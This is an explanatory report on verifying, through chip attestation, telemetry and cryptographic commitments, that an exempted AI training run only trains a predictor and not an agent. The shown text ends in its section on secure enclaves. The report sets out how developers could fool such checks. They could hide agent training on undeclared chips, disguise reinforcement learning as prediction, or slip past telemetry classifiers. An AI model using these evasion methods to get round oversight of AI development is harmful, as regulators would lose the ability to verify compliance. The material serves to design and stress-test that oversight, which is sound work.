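# Hardware attestation of exempted AI training runs

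## What would an exempted training run have to prove?

Hardware attestation of AI training uses security features in computer chips to give an outside party evidence of what a training run computed. Some researchers want governments to restrict the training of AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, while still allowing the training of systems that only make predictions. Attestation could help enforce such a law. A developer claiming the exemption would have to show that its run was of the permitted kind, using evidence that someone else could check.

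### Training runs and the chips behind them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time until the network scores well on some measure. Each adjustment is a training step, and a training run is the whole sequence of steps from the starting weights to the finished model. Training requires so much arithmetic that developers use accelerators, which are chips specialised for this work, such as GPUs and TPUs. They connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster so that all of them can work on the same model at once.

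The training objective largely determines what the model becomes. In predictive training, the data exist before the run starts, and the network's outputs don't affect what data it receives next. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then calculates a penalty from the probability p that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next batch.

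Reinforcement learning has no such answer key. The model produces an output, such as a piece of code or a move in a game, and a grader or simulated environment returns a reward. The program then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model's own outputs generate the data it learns from. Today's most powerful systems have usually gone through both kinds of training. They learn first by imitating human-written text and then by earning rewards for answers that users approve, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI without goals of its own.

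A predictive workload is training that fits a model to data fixed in advance, with no reward for actions and no interaction with an environment.

The example from here on is an invented run in which a company uses 10,000 accelerators for 90 days and takes 100,000 training steps, or one about every 78 seconds. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is about 3 × 10^25 operations in total. This is a big run but well short of the biggest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses.

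### Who wants to spare the predictors

The most detailed regulatory scheme of this type comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his scheme, developers of such systems would face strict, joint and several liability, meaning they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault, and every firm involved would share responsibility. A developer could qualify for ordinary liability instead by making an approved case that its system is weak, narrow or passive.

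Aguirre would also impose hard caps of 10^27 operations on training and 10^20 operations per second on running models, and would have a national agency register every training run above 10^25 operations. The invented run would have to be registered, though it uses about 3% of the training cap. Its cluster runs at 4 × 10^18 operations per second, above the 10^18 threshold at which Aguirre wants a remote "governor" to receive data from the chips and regularly renew their permission to compute.

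"Tool AI" would remain legal. Keep The Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future* includes in this category narrow systems, general systems at human level, and smart, general "oracles" that answer questions but stay passive. An expert-level oracle would still be strong in two of the three properties, intelligence and generality. Under Aguirre's risk tiers, its developer would have to register before training, then present a safety case and pass independent audits before deployment, so "exempt" slightly overstates the lighter treatment it would get.

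One complication is that Aguirre's term "passive" describes the finished system, regardless of how it was trained. The system must have very little ability to act or to carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, and this must hold even after modest modification. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned partly by reinforcement learning, yet Aguirre counts it among the least problematic systems because it is narrow and easy to control. A very capable text predictor could fail the same test if somebody could easily turn it into an agent. Aguirre concedes that this may be hard to prevent in anything extremely general and capable.

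Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who now leads research at LawZero, starts from the training method instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses them to give probabilistic answers to questions. They foresee it helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and assisting research on safer advanced AI. They hope policymakers will favour this path, but they propose a research plan, not a licensing scheme.

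The current version, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), specifies the training much more precisely. It must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective and every update to the weights depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's prior assumptions. The model's outputs in use may not feed back into training, and nobody may select later versions by how earlier versions' predictions turned out. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about preferred states of the world. Under these and other assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training pushes towards them.

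Requiring a fixed dataset is a better starting point for verifying an exemption than Aguirre's requirement of passivity, because a verifier would check the computation itself rather than predict what the model might do after someone modifies it.

But the safety argument covers only some predictive training. Bengio and colleagues also require a preparation stage that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true" throughout the data. They specify what this stage must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Ordinary next-word training on raw web text would also count as a predictive workload, but their argument doesn't cover it, because they think a model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives. A legislator would have to decide which of these two kinds of training to exempt. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or what happens when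 someone builds the predictor into an agent.

Training runs that are candidates for exemption may soon take place. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

### The state of the law

No law or licence appears to contain such an exemption as of December 2026. The United States has few rules from which a training run could be exempted. The Congressional Research Service knows of no federal guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to the news site Forkast. One bill on agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines on deploying them safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, Common Dreams reported, and would not cover training. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and, on Aguirre's reading, does nothing to prevent the development of human-level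 or superhuman general AI.

The closest thing to a training ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department. The invented run is three times over the threshold, so it would have to stop whether or not it was predictive.

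The bill's permanent prohibition depends on a system's capability. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentions no exemption for predictors, and a good enough oracle might well meet the first definition.

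If this bill led to an exemption, it would probably come through the department's rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building anything, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and such a plan would be a natural place to declare that a run is purely predictive. However, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

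### Provenance, completeness and conformity

If a government created the licence, the holder would first file a declared workload: the code, data, starting weights, hardware and amount of computation that the run will use. After the run, the holder would have to defend three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

Provenance is the claim that a particular model came from particular code and data. The starting weights matter as much as the data. The proof by Bengio and colleagues relies on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare among the networks that training might start from. It therefore doesn't cover a run that starts from the weights of an existing agent, even if the dataset is harmless.

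Completeness is the claim that nothing else ran. It is hard to prove because no amount of evidence about the declared run can establish it. The licence holder has to account for the rest of the time on its chips, and for any chips it did not declare.

Conformity is the claim that the declared workload is of the permitted kind. An honest developer can fail to establish this, because an inspector could read every line of the code and still disagree with the developer about whether it amounts to prediction, particularly if the law defines prediction loosely.

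Suppose a company carries out the invented run exactly as declared. The code is purely predictive, the data never change, and the model submitted for inspection is the one the run produced. But the company also has another 1,000 accelerators in the next hall that it did not declare, and over 90 days it uses them to train a copy of the weights into an agent by reinforcement learning. Provenance and conformity still hold, but completeness fails, which defeats the whole purpose of the licence.

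The hidden job in this story uses about 3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the declared run. On its own, it would fall below both the registration threshold in Aguirre's scheme and the pause threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Aguirre's accounting rules add the computation behind the original model to the computation used to modify it, which brings the agent's total to about 3.4 × 10^25, but this only helps if someone knows that the second job took place.

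Aguirre also lists "attested training" among the things that security features on chips could make possible, meaning cryptographic proof that particular code, data and amounts of computation went into a model. This would be valuable, but it would prove only the model's provenance. It would not prove to a regulator that the run was compliant, because it would not reveal the 1,000 chips next door.

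### Why a company's word might not be enough

The prover is the party that runs the chips and makes the claims, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. In a domestic licensing system, these would be a company and a regulator. Under a treaty, they could be two governments.

How much evidence the verifier needs depends on the kind of adversary it faces. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly and accepts the consequences. Evidence is mainly useful against covert adversaries. If a company gains G by cheating, loses L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × L. The Sanders–Casar bill would make L very large, with prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. But if the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to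 be a hundred times the gain to deter cheating, and p may be lower than that if the only evidence is the company's own statement. Against an overt adversary, attestation can at best provide early warning, and stopping the run requires some form of enforcement.

Distrust of company statements is already a political issue. In September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. The companies would presumably dispute that, but outsiders have little means of checking such pledges, so better evidence would be useful whoever is right.

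A company acting in good faith also has a reason to want checks, because it faces commercial pressure. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which each developer suspects its rivals of breaking the rules, fears falling behind if it follows them, and so races ahead. Evidence that rivals are complying would remove some of that pressure. Governments face the same problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states will hesitate to regulate their own developers without credible assurance that rival states are doing the same.

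The main reason to look to hardware for this evidence is that accelerators are physical objects that only a few firms know how to make and that an inspector can count, whereas anyone can copy code and data across a border in moments. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. A chip can also keep a record while the run is happening, but an inspector who arrives on day 91 and reads the company's files sees only what the company chose to keep.

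Developers have good reasons to want that record to reveal very little. The training code, data and weights are trade secrets, and they could leak from an inspector who holds copies. The worry is greater between rival states, because Petrie and colleagues note that thorough inspection could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology to a competitor. Ideally, a neutral third party would inspect everything and report only whether the rules had been followed, but they doubt that the major powers would trust any existing body to do this. Their alternative, the flexHEG, puts an auditable processor beside the accelerator to do the checking. It could confirm, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the exact amount.

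O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could also threaten civil liberties by giving governments a new surveillance tool and a way to suppress legitimate activity.

A verifier therefore wants to learn whether the three claims are true, and as little else as possible. Most techniques for this rely on two standard cryptographic tools.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Two files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for the functions in current use. A blind search for a 256-bit match would take around 2^128 attempts, or nearly three trillion years on the invented cluster, even at one attempt per operation.

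A company can use a hash to commit to its dataset without revealing it. Before the run, the company gives the regulator a hash of the dataset, called a commitment, from which the regulator cannot reconstruct the data. If the company later has to produce the dataset in a dispute, the regulator recomputes the hash, and a mismatch exposes any substitution. If the regulator could guess the dataset, for example because it is a well-known public one, the company mixes in a secret random number before hashing so that the regulator cannot confirm the guess. Commitments are also small. One hash for each of the 100,000 training steps would take up 3.2 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

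Predictive training suits this arrangement well because all of its data exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the company could commit to its code and environment beforehand, but much of the training data doesn't exist until training is under way.

A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not who produced it. Digital signatures can show who produced it, using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has been altered since it was signed. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice, as is finding two files with the same hash.

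If an accelerator contains a private key, it can sign statements. In Aguirre's description, each chip holds a unique key that nobody can access, and the regulator needs only a list of the corresponding public keys. A signed report such as "this chip loaded the program with this hash" then comes from a particular chip rather than from the company. The report is trustworthy only if the circuitry that writes it is accurate and the key stays secret from the chip's owner, who has physical possession of the machine and may have a strong motive to extract the key. An owner who obtained it could sign any report, and the regulator's check would still pass.

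A company can commit to its exact training code, and 10,000 trustworthy chips can sign that they ran it. To decide whether the run qualifies for the exemption, the regulator still has to work out whether that code trains a predictor or an agent.

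## Can hardware tell predictive training from training an agent?

A chip can most easily report the arithmetic it performs, but that arithmetic is almost the same for predictive training and simple reinforcement learning. Most of the visible differences are in where the training text comes from.

### One formula for both

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In predictive training, the penalty for a passage is the sum of −ln p(x_t | earlier tokens) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t.

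In reinforcement learning, the developer instead wants to maximize the average reward, Σ p(x)R(x), where R(x) is the reward for response x and the sum covers every response the model might write. There are too many responses to list, so the program estimates from a few samples how a change in the weights would change the average.

The gradient of p(x), meaning its rate of change with respect to each weight, equals p(x) times the gradient of ln p(x). The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of R(x) times the gradient of ln p(x). So the program can let the model write a few responses, treat each as a passage of training text, and multiply its penalty by its reward. This is the simplest policy gradient method. Most versions first subtract from each reward the average for several responses to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that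 did better than average and negative for those that did worse.

Both kinds of training then minimise the same expression:

loss = −Σ w_t ln p(x_t | earlier tokens)

The multiplier w_t is 1 for prediction and equals the advantage for the policy gradient. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on example answers as a policy gradient whose samples come from a fixed dataset and whose advantage is always 1.

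For example, a model might give the three tokens of the passage "close the valve" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The passage comes from the dataset in a predictive run, whereas in a reinforcement learning run the model wrote it as one of four responses. A simulated factory then returned a reward of 1 for one response and 0 for the other three. The average reward is 0.25, so the passage's advantage (its reward minus the average) is 0.75 if it was the successful response and −0.25 if it wasn't.

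| Token | Probability | Prediction (w = 1) | Rewarded response (w = 0.75) | Unrewarded response (w = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.520 | −0.173 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.167 | −0.056 |
| valve | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.040 | −0.347 |
| Total | | 2.303 | 1.727 | −0.576 |

In all three cases, the accelerators run a forward pass to compute the probabilities and a backward pass to compute the gradients. The rewarded response gives a gradient in the same direction as prediction does, but three-quarters as large, while the unrewarded response gives one in the opposite direction.

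Multiplying by w_t adds very little computation. Suppose the invented run trains a network with 500 billion weights. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass about four, for a total of about 3 × 10^12 operations, and multiplying by w_t adds one more.

Commercial software already uses the same command for both kinds of training. The AI company Thinking Machines rents out a training service called Tinker, and its *Loss Functions* documents the command. A prediction job supplies a multiplier for each token, and a reinforcement learning job supplies advantages in the same positions. Even prediction jobs use some multipliers other than 1, because they set the multiplier to zero for tokens in the user's prompt so that the model learns only from the answer.

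According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, customers can also write their own penalty, which never reaches the company's servers. The servers return the log-probabilities, the customer's computer calculates the multipliers, and the servers apply them to the ordinary prediction penalty. An inspector who examined every operation on those servers would see the multipliers but could not tell whether a reward had produced them.

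Negative multipliers are not conclusive evidence of agent training. Plain prediction doesn't use them, but *NFT* (2025) describes a way to learn from both right and wrong answers by maximum likelihood, the principle behind prediction. Extra steps in the training code are no more conclusive. Widely used reinforcement learning methods limit how far each update can move the model's probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues use the same limit when training on a fixed dataset.

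### What reinforcement learning needs besides the formula

The formula assumes the text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate it during the run. Each step therefore has several stages: the model generates responses, something scores them, and the program updates the weights and sends them back to the chips that generate responses. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that about 8,000 responses per step is typical for a model with 32 billion weights.

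This leaves four differences for a verifier to look for. In agent training, the chips generate text inside the training loop, and something computes rewards. Tools, users or other environments may send in information from outside. The model also learns from data created during the run.

Generation is the most conspicuous because it takes so long. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of a run on a 32-billion-weight model and found that generation took 49% of the time, or 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *ROSE* (2026), which studied agent training, found a share of over 70%. *History Rhymes* (2025) found over 95% when responses could run to 32,000 tokens or more. The share depends on the task and the engineering, but a predictive run needs hardly any generation, apart from occasional samples to check the model's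 progress.

### What each signal can reveal

Power is the easiest signal to measure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the best comparison. It reports the power draw of H100 chips during each stage of building Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Predictive training on the main dataset drew 620 to 649 watts per chip. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated text drew about 600 watts each, while the chips that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new text.

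A meter would therefore show a large difference on the updating chips but little, at least in average power, on the generating chips. Morrison and colleagues describe what the generating chips do as functionally identical to running a finished model for users. They measured energy use and didn't test whether anyone could identify a workload from the readings.

Chip activity over time gives another clue. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, plotted accelerator activity in six sessions. Predictive training kept all four chips busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts with lulls in between. But there was only one session per task, and developers have a strong financial reason to remove the lulls. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), chips sat idle while agents waited for tools to respond, until a scheduling change filled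 the gaps and raised output from 147 to 410 tokens per second. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and learning on the same chip at once. Ordinary efficiency work may well erase much of this signal, even if no one is trying to hide anything.

Performance counters, which tally events inside a chip such as memory reads and arithmetic operations, give more direct evidence. A model generates one token at a time for each response, and the chip must read the network's weights from memory for every new token. Memory speed therefore limits generation, as *History Rhymes* notes. Predictive training processes many tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic per read. A long period of heavy memory traffic and light arithmetic would suggest that a supposedly predictive run is generating text.

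A list of kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on an accelerator, could show the same thing more directly. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each reinforcement learning step into three workloads: processing a prompt, generating tokens, and training. A predictive run would have little use for kernels specialised for generating tokens, except to produce an occasional sample. The kernels for training, however, would look much the same in both kinds of run.

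Memory use can also point to generation, because a generating chip stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already written. It may also show extra models. According to *Jet-RL*, a standard reinforcement learning system typically has four models, including the one in training. At two bytes per weight, each extra copy of the invented model would take a terabyte. Simpler methods use fewer models, so a verifier who finds only one can't conclude much.

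Network traffic is the best place to look for outside inputs. A predictive run can load its data before it starts and then run offline, but an agent learning to use live websites needs an outside connection during training. Inside the cluster, both kinds of run move enormous amounts of data, so the direction of traffic is more informative than its volume. *RLBoost* (2025) describes how new weights are used for generation immediately after each update. Repeated one-way transfers of the whole model to chips that send back text would be hard to explain in a predictive run.

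Capping traffic inside the cluster wouldn't help tell predictive training from training an agent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested such caps as a way to block training while still letting companies run finished models. On two small machines, training produced about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between them, and running a model produced about 10 kilobytes per second. An exemption for predictive training would have to permit the heavy traffic that the cap is meant to block. They also warn that the cap might miss reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generation, but they left testing this for later.

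The rewards themselves are very hard to detect because a reward can be a single number per response. At four bytes each, the rewards for 8,000 responses take up only 32 kilobytes per step. If a separate model does the grading, however, its work shows up as extra computation.

### Tests on real workloads

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough test of what a chip's own sensors can reveal. It used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data transfer. None of these exposes the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The workloads included training language and image models, running finished models, scientific simulation,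 rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into short windows, mostly of 30 seconds, and summarised each one in 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, to classify the windows. On runs outside its training data, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was above 99%. Against an evader who knew how the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87% of disguised training when it had not been trained on that disguise.

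They also tested a simpler rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to bytes read from memory, which is usually high in training. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, about 35% had ratios within the range typical of training. A verifier therefore needs the pattern over time, not just a snapshot of the ratio.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether their classifier could tell if a chip was training a model. The licence requires a further distinction between predictive training and reinforcement learning, which both count as training. Their catalogue of runs lists no reinforcement learning, so the 98.2% result is not direct evidence on whether telemetry can tell a predictor's training from an agent's.

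Other tests from 2026 share this limitation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 accelerator and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The most recognisable part of training was the brief moment when the program updates the weights, which also occurs in reinforcement learning. The interval between updates might be more useful, since a reinforcement learning system has to generate text then, but the recordings included no reinforcement learning runs.

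A meter for a whole building loses even more detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm created when thousands of chips alternate, about once a second, between computing and exchanging results. On simulated data, they detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They say that their method detects a repeating schedule, not training as such. Two training runs with different objectives can have the same schedule.

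No published test appears to have measured how well any of these signals separates prediction from reinforcement learning. The power readings for Olmo 3 suggest that telling the two apart may often be easy when the operator isn't hiding anything. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might label the generating chips as running a finished model, which would itself be suspicious on a cluster licensed only for prediction.

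It would also raise many false alarms. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows as training. The invented run has about 2.6 billion chip-windows of 30 seconds, so if that rate carried over, a compliant company would set off more than 28 million alarms in 90 days. A regulator would therefore have to look for sustained patterns across many chips. Even then, it would learn only that the cluster was generating text, which two cases show is an unreliable guide to whether a run trains an agent.

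### An agent made from recordings

Suppose a company trains a new model to predict the next token in millions of records of an existing AI agent at work. Each record contains a goal, what the agent observed, and what it did next. The data are fixed, there is no reward, and the model interacts with nothing, so the training meets the definition of a predictive workload. But a model that accurately predicts what a competent agent would do next can act as an agent if someone connects it to tools and carries out its predictions. Researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning, the term *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses for ordinary training on expert demonstrations.

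The records may also reflect rewards from an earlier stage. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, a method in which a model writes several answers to each maths problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary prediction. In the three-token example, this means discarding the three unrewarded responses and training on the fourth with w = 1. The loss is 2.303, the same as in the prediction column, because the reward was used only to select the text for the dataset.

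In one experiment, this worked almost as well as standard reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 23.6% on three maths tests before training and 52.3% after RAFT. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, brought the same model to 52.5% and 56.3%, so RAFT achieved about 88% of the better method's gain. Xiong and colleagues repeated the cycle many times, with fresh answers from the improved model, and a single pass over one fixed dataset would probably achieve less. They tested mathematics rather than agency, but *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) applies the same kind of filtering to records of agents doing travel, banking and office tasks.

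No sensor could catch this, because the computation really is predictive, but the data contains the evidence. If the agent records amounted to 20 billion tokens, roughly what the chips updating Olmo 3's larger reasoning model processed during reinforcement learning, they would make up 0.2% of the invented run's dataset. If the company has committed to the dataset, a regulator can demand randomly chosen passages. Among 5,000 passages of equal length, about ten would come from agent records, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 22,000.

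Finding records of goal-directed behavior in training data is easier than deciding which ones to ban. People often describe in ordinary web text how they pursued a goal step by step, so banning every such passage would leave little to train on. A workable rule might ban the recorded output of AI agents but allow these human accounts, from which a model would still learn something about agency.

### A predictor that samples from itself

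The Scientist AI raises the opposite problem. One candidate method for training its theory generator is the generative flow network, which Bengio helped develop. The network is trained to generate each theory x with a probability proportional to a score R(x), such as the theory's prior plausibility times the probability it gives to the observed data. This probability equals R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible theories, but there are far too many theories to calculate Z directly.

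Instead, the network builds theories piece by piece, samples some from itself, scores them, and adjusts its weights to reduce a mismatch such as

(ln Z + ln p(x) − ln R(x))²

where the program learns an estimate of Z along the way. The mismatch is zero for every theory exactly when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

The gradient of this expression brings back the formula for policy gradients. Apart from a factor of two, each sampled theory gets the multiplier

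w = ln R(x) − ln p(x) − ln Z

Here ln R(x) acts as the reward, −ln p(x) is a bonus for theories that the network rarely produces, and ln Z is the baseline. This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward plus the entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are.

The two methods also have the same optimum. The average of ln R(x) plus the entropy equals ln Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(x) and R(x)/Z. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at p(x) = R(x)/Z, the distribution the flow network is trained to match. This holds if each theory can be built in only one order, as with text written from left to right. Otherwise the reward needs a correction.

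If two theories score 3 and 1, a flow network learns to produce them 75% and 25% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the entropy term would learn to produce only the first. A scientist needs the 75–25 split to know how uncertain to be about the two theories.

Training a flow network would probably produce power and performance-counter readings like those of reinforcement learning, because it also generates samples during training, computes scores, and learns from the samples. A detector tuned to catch reinforcement learning could therefore flag a system that the exemption is supposed to encourage. Yet if the score depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, this training seems to satisfy the consequence-invariance requirement that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026.

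Outside input is the only one of the four differences that such a run reliably lacks, and its absence doesn't prove that the run is harmless. A program given only the rules of Go can learn to play by competing against itself on a sealed cluster. That program is scored on success at a task, whereas the Scientist AI is scored on how well it fits the data. Finding out what a score measures requires someone to read the code that computes it.

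### A specification that a verifier could check

A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by licensing a narrower kind of run that is easier to check. The specification below is an inference from the evidence above, not a published proposal.

1. Before the first step, the licence holder commits to the starting weights, the data, and all the code, including anything that computes a penalty, multiplier or score.
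2. From the first step to the last, no information enters the cluster from outside, except for a short list of maintenance commands such as pausing the run or replacing a broken chip.
3. The run generates no more than a fixed number of tokens, and none of them enters the training penalty.

With these commitments, a regulator can settle the conformity claim largely by reading code and sampling data, instead of inferring the objective from a power trace. The starting weights are simplest to check if they are random numbers generated from a published seed, because the regulator can regenerate them and confirm that the company did not start from an existing agent. A company continuing from an earlier model should have to show that the earlier run met the same conditions. Otherwise it could carry out RAFT as a series of individually licensed runs, generating and filtering text elsewhere between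 them.

The ban on outside input excludes live users, websites, remote graders and Tinker's arrangement, in which a computer elsewhere supplies the multipliers. It would also burden honest developers, who often adjust the data or settings midway through a run and would need a new commitment for each change. Experiments are a bigger problem, because a licence that covered only the final run would leave most of the computing unexamined. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours spent on Olmo 3 went to trials, failed runs and other development work.

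The cap on generation deals with self-play and other environments hidden in the code. It has to be an absolute number, because even a small percentage of a run this size is a lot of text. Generating a token with the invented model takes about 10^12 operations, so 1% of the run's arithmetic could generate 300 billion tokens. That is 16 times the 18.7 billion tokens processed by the chips that updated the model in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. A cap of 100 million tokens would allow 1,000 per training step, which should be plenty for checking the model's progress.

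Sensors could help enforce the cap against large violations. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used about 9% as many GPU-hours as its main predictive training, and that much generation should be visible in power or memory readings. Sensors would probably miss an excess of a few million tokens. To detect an excess that small, the verifier would need evidence of which code ran, or a processor beside the chip that checks the computation directly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a processor could provide, among other things, proof that certain operations did not take place.

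A Scientist AI trained as a flow network would fail the third condition. It would need a separate class of licence with a much higher cap and permission to learn from its own samples. This licence would require an inspector to read the scoring code and agree that it compares theories only with the committed data.

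## How does remote attestation tie a model to its code and data?

An inspector who has read and approved a company's training code still needs evidence that the chips ran that code. Remote attestation can provide it by having the hardware sign a statement of what software it loaded, which a distant party can then check. The basic statement covers only the software present when a job starts, but adding a few hashes can turn it into a certificate for the resulting model.

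### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer fuses a private signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. In Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before the current Rubin, the private key never reaches software, firmware or the host computer, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

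When the chip powers on, it loads its software in layers, and each layer checks the next. Secure boot refuses to load anything without the right signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed and block any change to it until the next reset. Measured boot instead keeps a record of what loaded. Before a piece of software runs, the layer below hashes it and updates a register:

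new value = H(old value ∥ hash of the next piece)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a machine that has loaded an altered driver can't reach the value the approved driver would have produced.

Suppose the regulator wants a report from one machine in the invented run.

1. The regulator picks a fresh random number and sends it to the machine.
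2. The hardware puts the number, the boot measurements and its security settings into a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the one from the factory.
3. The regulator checks the signature, which shows that a genuine chip produced the report.
4. The regulator looks for the random number. Without this check, the company could resend a report it had saved from a day when the machine was running approved software.
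5. The regulator compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should give.

Chip makers supply reference values for their own firmware and drivers, and Nvidia runs a service that compares measurements against them. Nobody supplies a reference value for a company's own training program, so the regulator would have to build the program from the source code its inspectors had read and hash the result. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file, which ordinary build tools don't guarantee.

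Even a perfect match is evidence about only one moment. NVIDIA describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at startup, and the hypothetical run continues for another 90 days, so something has to stop the machine's operator from altering the program after it starts.

### Joining a CPU and a GPU

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks even the machine's own operating system from accessing it. Intel's SGX, an early design, protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can move existing software into it with few changes.

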